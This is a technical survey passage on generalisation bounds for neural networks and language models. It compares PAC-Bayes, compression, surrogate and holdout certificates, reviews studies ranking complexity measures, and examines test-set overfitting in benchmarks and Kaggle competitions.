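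In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the KL divergence was only 1.6, or about two bits, so the posterior had hardly moved from the prior. The reported compression results are similar, with the model improving only marginally, if at all, after the base stage. These bounds are much closer to the test error, but they do little to explain why training on most of the data worked, because nearly all the learning took place in the base stage, which their complexity terms do not count. Examples used to train the base model also cannot be used to compute the bound.

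### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues mainly aim to certify an ordinary trained network without modifying it. They train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, which has a good bound of its own, and measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled examples. The original network's risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus the probability that the two disagree, by the argument that Kääriäinen and Langford used for retrained classifiers.

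The table gives their average results at 99% confidence. In the compression rows, the surrogate is a base model plus an update of 30 or 40 bytes.

| Data and type of surrogate | Surrogate's test error | Bound for surrogate | Original network's test error | Bound for original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, compression | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| MNIST, PAC-Bayes | 0.82% | 2.28% | 0.50% | 4.83% |
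| CIFAR-10, compression | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |
| CIFAR-10, PAC-Bayes | 11.33% | 14.04% | 5.84% | 28.13% |

These certificates are far better than a norm bound for the same networks, which exceeded 300 million per cent on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10 they are about five or six times the original network's error, partly because the method can count the surrogate's mistakes twice. If the original network were perfect, the two models would disagree exactly where the surrogate errs, and the bound would be at least twice the surrogate's risk. A surrogate that is much worse than the original therefore can't give a tight certificate, even if its own risk is known precisely.

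The smallest bounds, 1.8% for MNIST and 17.4% for CIFAR-10, are also holdout bounds, because the surrogates were trained on a random subset of the labelled data and tested on the rest.

They also certified two language models fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. This time they trained the surrogates on the unlabelled examples as well, to imitate the original models. They used the same examples to measure how much the surrogates disagreed with the originals, so the bound includes the surrogate's code length twice. The loss had a maximum of 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152.

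The disagreement measure is also useful when neither model has a non-vacuous risk bound. After rounding the weights of these language models to four bits, Bazinet and colleagues could guarantee that the error rate changed by at most about 2 percentage points. A developer can use such a guarantee to justify replacing a model with a version that needs less memory.

### Bounds for text prediction

Language models raise two further problems. Their usual loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or part of a word), which grows without limit as the probability the model gives the correct token approaches zero. Encoding billions of weights also requires a very long code. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues addressed the first problem by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which makes the loss bounded. For the second, they used SubLoRA,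 which encodes only a change to the initial weights. The change consists of products of thin matrices that depend on a short list of trainable numbers.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, explains why a bound can improve as models grow. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing keep the number of weights per training token roughly constant. In larger models, the loss varies less from token to token, which reduces sampling error, as in Bernstein's inequality. Rounding the weights also reduces accuracy less, so a shorter code achieves the same accuracy.

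Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, count features inside the model instead of bits in its weights. They fix a trained language model and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then use separate text to find a pool of P features, out of m in the dictionary, that covers nearly everything the model activates. Each possible pool defines one restricted predictor, so there are finitely many predictors and the Occam bound applies. Further terms account for the accuracy lost by using the autoencoder and for inputs that need features outside the pool.

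With 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.86 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.35 for the restricted predictor. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.39. The term for the number of pools makes up about half of each bound.

Much of that penalty is avoidable, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replace the logarithm of the number of pools with the upper limit P ln(em/P), which is very loose when the pool contains almost the whole dictionary. For GPT-2 this limit is about 24,600. Choosing which 24,390 of 24,576 features to keep is the same as choosing which 186 to drop, and the logarithm of the exact number of choices is only about 1,090. Using the exact count would reduce the penalty from 6.96 bits to about 1.5 and the whole bound to about 9.4.

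The evidence that feature counts explain generalisation is weak. The bound's complexity penalty for GPT-2 is 6.95 bits on random tokens, which nobody can predict, and almost the same on English. The bound rises to 25.23 on random tokens mainly because the measured loss is higher. The paper concedes that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed language model would give a tighter certificate, but defends its own bound as an explanation.

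### Certifying a model tuned by reinforcement learning

The most informative bounds so far for large language models concern the change that fine-tuning makes. In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang proved generalization bounds for fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They had fine-tuned the model by rewarding answers that a program could check, such as the solution to an equation or code that passes its tests.

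A language model picks its tokens at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. This randomness adds to the sampling error from the choice of questions. The proof uses a standard technique to separate it from the model. One draws all the noise in advance, adds it to the model's scores for each token, and picks the token with the highest total. With suitable noise, this gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the question, the noise and the weights, so Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound apply to both the questions and the noise.

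Let A(h) be the model's expected accuracy on new questions and Â(h) its average accuracy on n training questions with k sampled answers each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h with a code of C bits satisfies

A(h) ≥ Â(h) − (1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The term 2 ln C accounts for specifying the length of the code. The factor 1/√k accounts for the randomness in the answers, and the developer can reduce it by sampling more answers.

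The remaining task is to make C small without losing accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues do this in three stages:

1. They train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning. The teacher is the base model plus a large set of adjustable weights, with no limit on its description length.
2. They train a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student has only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. It writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This gives much more guidance than a single reward per answer.
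3. They round the 3,984 numbers to five levels and compress the result.

The bound includes no penalty for using the teacher, because the union bound covers every possible student, however the developer found it. Training the student directly by reinforcement learning, instead of by imitation, gave bounds about 15% lower on average. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, though their descriptions were about 15,000 times shorter on average.

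For mathematics, the compressed numbers take 7,642 bits. The five levels take 80 more, and recording that there are five takes 4. The total is 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. The adjustments for programming and general knowledge compress better because more than 80% of them round to the same level near zero.

We can recompute the penalty for mathematics from these figures. C ln 2 is 5,355, and the two smaller terms bring the sum to 5,377. Dividing by twice the 456,285 questions and taking the square root gives 0.077. With 64 answers per question, the factor in front is 1.125, so the penalty for size is 0.086. The researchers measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training questions to save computing time, which adds 0.022. The bound is therefore 10.9 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. The same calculation for all four data sets, with δ = 0.05, gives:

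| Data set | Training questions | Compressed size in bits | Penalty for size, in points | Total penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, from school level to olympiads | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming tasks with unit tests | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge, including medicine and law | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Translating questions into database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

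These values agree with the published range of 6 to 11 points. Database queries have the smallest penalty despite having the longest code, because they have five times as many questions. Evaluating every training question would remove the extra 2.2 points.

All four bounds also exceed the measured accuracy of the untuned base model, by 9 to 51 points. This is a harder test than beating random guessing, because passing it certifies that tuning improved accuracy on new questions. Part of the improvement may come from the student learning the required answer format. The checker for database queries, for instance, accepts only answers inside particular tags.

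### Certifying a prompt

A developer can also change a language model's behaviour by changing only its prompt. The hypotheses are then prompts, and a language model supplies the prior because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. A short, natural prompt gets a high probability and so a small penalty. Akinwande and colleagues applied this idea in 2023 to image classifiers controlled by text prompts. They obtained bounds often within a few percentage points of the test error, but they had thousands of examples.

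In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used only 150 to 300 training examples to bound the error of prompts for deciding whether an online comment contains hate speech. They improved the prior by conditioning it on a sentence saying that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow, and they searched for the prompt with the lowest bound instead of the lowest training error.

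The selected prompt was "Is this hate speech?", with a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. Searching for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt with a lower training error of 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was vacuous. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so this is only weak evidence that minimising the bound leads to better prompts.

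Madras and colleagues also tried a prior built from prompts that had done well in an earlier search. The chosen prompt had the lowest test error, 10.4%, but its bound was 69.5%. Such a prior gives a valid bound only if the earlier search used different examples. The best bound, 46.8%, is non-vacuous but of little practical use, as they acknowledge. With so few examples, even a four-word prompt loosens the bound a lot.

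### Pretraining, new domains and excess risk

Bounds for fine-tuned models and prompts assume that the pretrained model, as part of a code or prior, was fixed before the sample was drawn. This may be false if the developer pretrained the model on the same public data. Qwen3.5 dates from February 2026, and several of the question collections Zhu and colleagues used were public in 2025. If the pretraining text included those questions with their answers, the base model depends on the sample and the stated guarantee no longer follows. This is less of a concern for models tuned on private records.

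The certificates also apply only to new cases from the same distribution as the training examples. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three subjects, but they needed labelled questions from those subjects to certify the results. The certificate then no longer depends on the code length and becomes a holdout bound. This bound exceeded the base model's accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations. The student tuned on mathematics transferred best, while the student tuned on database queries had a bound on mathematics 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

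None of the certificates described here limits excess risk. A bound may show that a student model answers at least 60% of questions correctly, but the model might answer 80% correctly with different values for the same 3,984 parameters. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on L*, which training by gradient descent does not provide.

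## How bounds compare with measured test error

Because L* is unknown, experiments usually compare bounds with the test error or the generalisation gap instead of the excess risk. Researchers check whether a bound is close to the test error, whether it ranks models in the right order, and whether it is lower than a holdout bound computed from the same labelled examples.

A bound can rank networks correctly and still be far from their test errors, or the reverse. Suppose three networks have test errors of 2%, 3% and 4%. Bounds of 60%, 70% and 80% rank them correctly but are useless as certificates. Bounds of 6%, 5.5% and 5% are much closer to the test errors but rank the networks in reverse. Exact upper confidence limits from 10,000 held-out examples would be about 2.3%, 3.3% and 4.3%, which are closer than either set of bounds and rank the networks correctly.

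Values vary between kinds of bound, from 2.28% to more than 300 million per cent in the MNIST experiments of Bazinet and colleagues. Testing whether a bound ranks networks correctly by test error requires many more networks than comparing values.

### Ranking 2,187 networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of how well generalisation measures rank networks. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, the optimiser and the penalty on large weights. Three values for each of these seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise have predicted which networks did well. Repeats and a second image dataset brought the total to more than 10,000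 networks.

Jiang and colleagues calculated more than 40 complexity measures for each network. Some were generalisation bounds without their constants, and others were quantities suspected of affecting generalisation. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means that the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly.

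This score can make a measure look better than it is. A measure that reflects only a network's depth, with networks of equal depth ranked at random, would score 0.36. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation among networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged it over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average.

| Measure | Correlation over all pairs | Average when one setting changes |
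|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

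Sharpness is high if a small change to the weights in the worst direction raises the training error to 10%. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. The VC dimension has a negative score because deeper and wider networks had smaller gaps. The spectral-norm bound ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would have predicted better than most of the other measures did.

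The best measure is only part of a sharpness bound, and the complete bound did no better than the older version in the table. The measure's success is therefore stronger evidence for the idea that sharpness matters than for any proven guarantee. Even this measure had a correlation of only 0.15 when dropout alone changed.

### Looking for a measure that never fails

An average can hide settings in which a measure is always wrong. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argued that a theory is only as strong as its weakest prediction and scored 24 measures by their worst case.

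They compared pairs of configurations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of two layers against three. They trained ten networks per configuration from different random starts, which gives 100 comparisons per pair. They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise. A measure's error on a pair is the weighted share of comparisons in which it predicts the wrong direction, and its robust error is the highest such share over all pairs.

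In more than 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of configurations on which it was always wrong. The type of change mattered:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some norm measures grew with the sample size for shallow, narrow networks.
- Most measures failed on most changes of depth. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth rose from three to four and failed completely from four to five.
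- Width changed the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 pairs of configurations remained after the noise filter. Every measure had a worst-case error close to 1 on these.
- Norm measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

The worst case over so many configurations is a severe test, and a measure that fails it could still be useful. When only house-number images were considered, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of configurations. The two studies also disagree about averages, which is more troubling. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, while in the earlier study the best sharpness measure had a correlation of 0.82 with it. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and those in the later one did not, and the ranges of the settings also differed. How well a measure ranks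 networks therefore depends on which networks the researcher trains.

*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) repeated the worst-case test on medical images. Flatness and path measures were the most reliable, but many measures again failed completely in at least one setting.

### Sharpness and path norms in later experiments

Both studies used small convolutional networks, and sharpness has predicted the gap less well on later models. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) examines versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet. Among those trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the sharper models had smaller gaps. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation between sharpness and the gap for GPT-2 trained with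 AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. Each paper also proposes a new measure that did better in its own experiments, but sharpness looked just as promising in 2019.

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) reports that pretrained vision and language models had better test performance when their final-layer representations of the inputs had fewer effective dimensions. The models differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that having fewer dimensions caused the better performance.

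Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, changed one training choice at a time, keeping the data and architecture fixed. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. With one optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Cutting the second optimiser's learning rate tenfold brought the norm back above 100,000, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely differed between the three versions.

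They also prove that, for some networks, a suitable learning-rate schedule can make the weights arbitrarily large without changing any prediction at any point in training. A measure that depends on the size of the weights will then also grow without limit, although the risk hasn't changed.

Some researchers regard sensitivity to the optimiser as a merit, because the optimiser influences which classifier training finds. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when the classifier changes, but they object to large swings in the measure when the test error stays almost the same.

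### Loose bounds and bounds of the wrong shape

A reader of *The State of Tight Bounds* objected to judging bounds by their values at all, arguing that many loose bounds had usefully guided algorithm design and that a demand for tightness would have ruled them out. The objection is reasonable when bounds are used to rank models, because if a bound exceeds every model's risk by exactly 0.40, the model with the lowest bound also has the lowest risk.

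But the gap between bound and risk may differ from model to model. Suppose two models have risks of 0.10 and 0.12, and their bounds are 0.50 and 0.45. Both bounds are correct, but choosing the lower one selects the worse model. The same reader gave the extreme case of bounding the error rate by 1 + θ² for any parameter θ. This bound always holds and is lowest at θ = 0, but that is no reason to set θ to zero.

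Another reader replied that the curve of a training-set bound often has the wrong shape as well as the wrong height. According to this reader, Matthias Seeger, who had developed such bounds, reported at a workshop that some of them did not follow the true error as a tuning parameter changed. Minimising such a bound would then give a poor value for the parameter. The spectral-norm bound in the 2019 experiments and the norm bounds that grow with the sample size have the same fault.

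Langford answered that the harm from minimising a bound depends on how loose it is. Let s be the amount by which the best model's bound exceeds its risk. The selected model's risk is at most its own bound, which is at most the best model's bound, which equals the best model's risk plus s. If s is 0.02, the selected model's risk is therefore at most 0.02 above the best model's, but if s is 0.40, this limit is almost useless, and only experiments can show whether the bound ranks models well.

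### Training-set and holdout bounds on equal data

A fair comparison of training-set and holdout bounds uses the same total number of labelled examples for each. A holdout bound requires setting some of them aside from training, so the training-set bound should compare best on small samples.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, note that Langford's 2005 experiments had already favoured holdout bounds over PAC-Bayes bounds on data sets of about 145 examples. They tested smaller sets of 30 and 60 examples under conditions favourable to PAC-Bayes, using artificial two-class problems with a single numerical input. On 80,000 practice tasks, they trained one learning algorithm to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound, including the choice of prior and the form of the bound, and another to minimise the holdout bound. They compared the two on 1,024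 new tasks with δ = 0.1.

The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than holdout bounds from the Chernoff inequality, a common approximation to the binomial distribution. The exact binomial holdout bound, with 12 of the 30 examples used for training and 18 for testing, was the lowest.

If a classifier makes one error on 18 held-out examples, the Chernoff approximation raises the upper limit on its error rate from the exact value of 0.199 to 0.244. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the usual PAC-Bayes argument can be lower, on average, than an expression that reduces to the Chernoff limit when the posterior equals the prior. Better tuning therefore can't make a PAC-Bayes bound match the exact limit, which would need a new proof technique.

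However, with the 40% split, the classifier with the lowest certificate had about twice the actual risk of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all 30 examples. The holdout method is therefore the better choice here only for someone who has to prove an error rate. Langford's *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds* proposed a way to combine training and held-out examples in a single bound.

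### Test sets that thousands of people use

Researchers who use a public benchmark see earlier results before they design their next model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the holdout guarantee then no longer applies, because the new models depend on the test data.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured how much submissions overfitted to the test set in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public score after every submission, but learn their private score only when the competition ends. A submission that has overfitted to the public part will do worse on the private one.

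We can compare their measurements with the union bound. If k submissions are fixed in advance, the public accuracy of any of them exceeds its true accuracy by at most √(ln(k/δ)/(2n)), where n is the size of the public part. If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the bound has to cover every sequence of scores that competitors might have seen. Each score has n + 1 possible values, so the bound grows to roughly √(k ln(n + 1)/(2n)). The table applies both formulas, with δ = 0.05, to the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions.

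| Competition | Submissions | Public test examples | Limit if fixed in advance | Limit if adaptive | Public score of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 0.5 points | 94 points | close to private |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 1.0 points | none | about 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 4.5 points | none | about 1 point too low |
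| Cdiscount images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 0.3 points | 27 points | close to private |

The measured gaps are far below the adaptive limit, so that limit is almost useless. The simpler limit is much closer to the measured gaps, and in the Allstate competition the gap was about equal to it. The simpler limit doesn't strictly apply to competitors who react to their scores, but it gives a better idea of how much overfitting to expect.

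The wider results were similar. Among the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the clear exceptions had a split that was not properly random, data from only seven people, or a public test set of 90 examples. Statistical tests did find larger differences than random splitting would produce, especially among the top submissions, but these were typically below one percentage point. Many competitors use the same software libraries, so their models probably make many of the same errors and have fewer chances of a lucky score than the same number of independent models would.

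These competitors were trying to build good models, but a model can also be tuned to the test data on purpose. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites a recent experiment in which one model tuned this way reached the top ranks of a set of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

### Harder images in the rebuilt test sets

Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested two of the most heavily reused benchmarks by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the original collection procedures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they report that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. This looks like severe overfitting, but the new images may also come from a slightly different distribution. The increase in error has three parts:

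new test error − old test error = (risk on old distribution − old test error) + (risk on new distribution − risk on old distribution) + (new test error − risk on new distribution)

Overfitting to the old test set affects only one of the three parts of the difference between old and new test error. The other two are the change of distribution and sampling error in the new test set.

The pattern across models helps to separate the first two. Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test set to about 1.1. If researchers had gradually fitted the old test sets, the latest gains would have shrunk on new images. The models also ranked in almost the same order on the old and new test sets. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

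The union bound supports the same conclusion. If a million models are fixed in advance and tested on ImageNet's 50,000 original evaluation images, no model's measured accuracy would exceed its true accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points. Kaggle's random splits avoid the problem of interpretation because both parts of the test set come from the same distribution.

### Certifying a deployed model

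A certificate is tight enough if it lies below the highest error rate the application can tolerate, and it must also cover the model people will use. If the limit is 5% and a classifier errs on 4% of its held-out examples, about 1,300 such examples are enough to certify with 95% confidence that its error rate is below the limit. Holdout bounds therefore meet the standard whenever a modest number of fresh labels is available.

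In their comparison of methods, Bazinet and colleagues list no family of bounds that is computable and non-vacuous, works for any model and needs no additional data. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds restrict the form of the model, norm bounds are vacuous, and their own method needs unlabelled examples. Training-set bounds are most useful when fresh labels are very expensive.

Neither kind protects against a change of distribution. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the drop of at least 11 points was many times larger than sampling error could reasonably explain. A developer who updates a model repeatedly also needs new test data from time to time. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after use.

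### Choosing between models

A developer choosing between models needs only the order of their risks, so a bound is good enough if its looseness varies less from model to model than the risks do. The ranking experiments show that no existing measure meets this standard across ordinary changes of architecture and training, although a measure may work within a narrow family of models. Lozano's random-label penalty, for example, worked well for choosing the number of intervals.

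Validation data give a more reliable ranking of models, even after heavy use. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 image and text classifiers by repeating a search over 30 configurations 30 times for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. In every repeat, they selected one configuration by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. Selecting on the test set raised the reported test accuracy by an average of 0.08 to 2.8 points, depending on the architecture and benchmark. For 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between repeats.

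Tuning every architecture on the test set left the ranking unchanged on three benchmarks and swapped one pair of adjacent architectures on each of the other two. The best architecture stayed the same on all five. However, tuning only one model on the test set and its competitors on validation data made the comparison unfair, and allowed 18 of the 40 models to overtake a competitor.

Overfitting to validation data also seems to be limited in ordinary tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds none in about 60% of searches. In those searches, the final configuration did at least as well on test data as any configuration that had the best validation score earlier in the search.

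### Planning a sample

A loose bound overstates the sample size needed by more than it overstates the excess risk. Excess risk in the agnostic case falls as 1/√n, so a bound that is ten times too high calls for a sample a hundred times too large. For the linear classifier with 100 features, the VC bound requires about 920,000 examples to guarantee an excess risk of 0.05. The lower bound shows only that no learner can guarantee this on every distribution with fewer than about 1,200. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 800, and a particular problem may need fewer examples than either. Bounds are tighter in some special cases, such as finite classes, and the error on Cohn and Tesauro's real-valued tasks came within a small constant factor of a worst-case bound.

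For most projects it is safer to train on several smaller samples, measure the test error at each size and extend the curve to larger sizes. This relies on the curve keeping its shape, which no theorem guarantees for an unknown distribution.

Planning a test set is much easier. To estimate an error rate near 10% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3,500 examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the low error rate, gives about 18,400. Even the larger number is practical in many applications.

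### Explaining generalisation

An explanation should predict how error changes when the data, the architecture or the training method changes. A holdout bound is accurate but can't predict this, because it only measures the error of one finished classifier.

A bound close to the measured test error doesn't necessarily explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis examined the compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues had presented as an explanation of generalisation. The complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set or between MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10. Much of the bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which rose towards its test error as the sample grew. Ordinary networks have almost no training error, so the bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network works. A standard PAC-Bayes measure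 similarly had nearly identical values for three image sets of very different difficulty.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show that a bound can be valid even if the quantity it depends on does not affect the risk. When training selects the shortest weight vector that separates the examples by a fixed margin, the length of that vector gives a correct bound on the risk. But the length only reflects how the data and the training rule interacted, and rescaling the weights after training changes their length without changing the risk.

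The most successful candidate in Zhang and Louis's tests is a PAC-Bayes bound that doesn't use the trained network's weights. It depends instead on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels. On two-class versions of the three image sets, the bound was close to the test error, ranked the sets correctly by difficulty and followed their learning curves. It can't explain differences between optimisers, because it doesn't depend on how the network was trained. Researchers also calculate it with an approximation for extremely wide networks, which leaves out the features that real networks learn. Zhang and Louis regard extending such bounds to modern networks as a major open problem.
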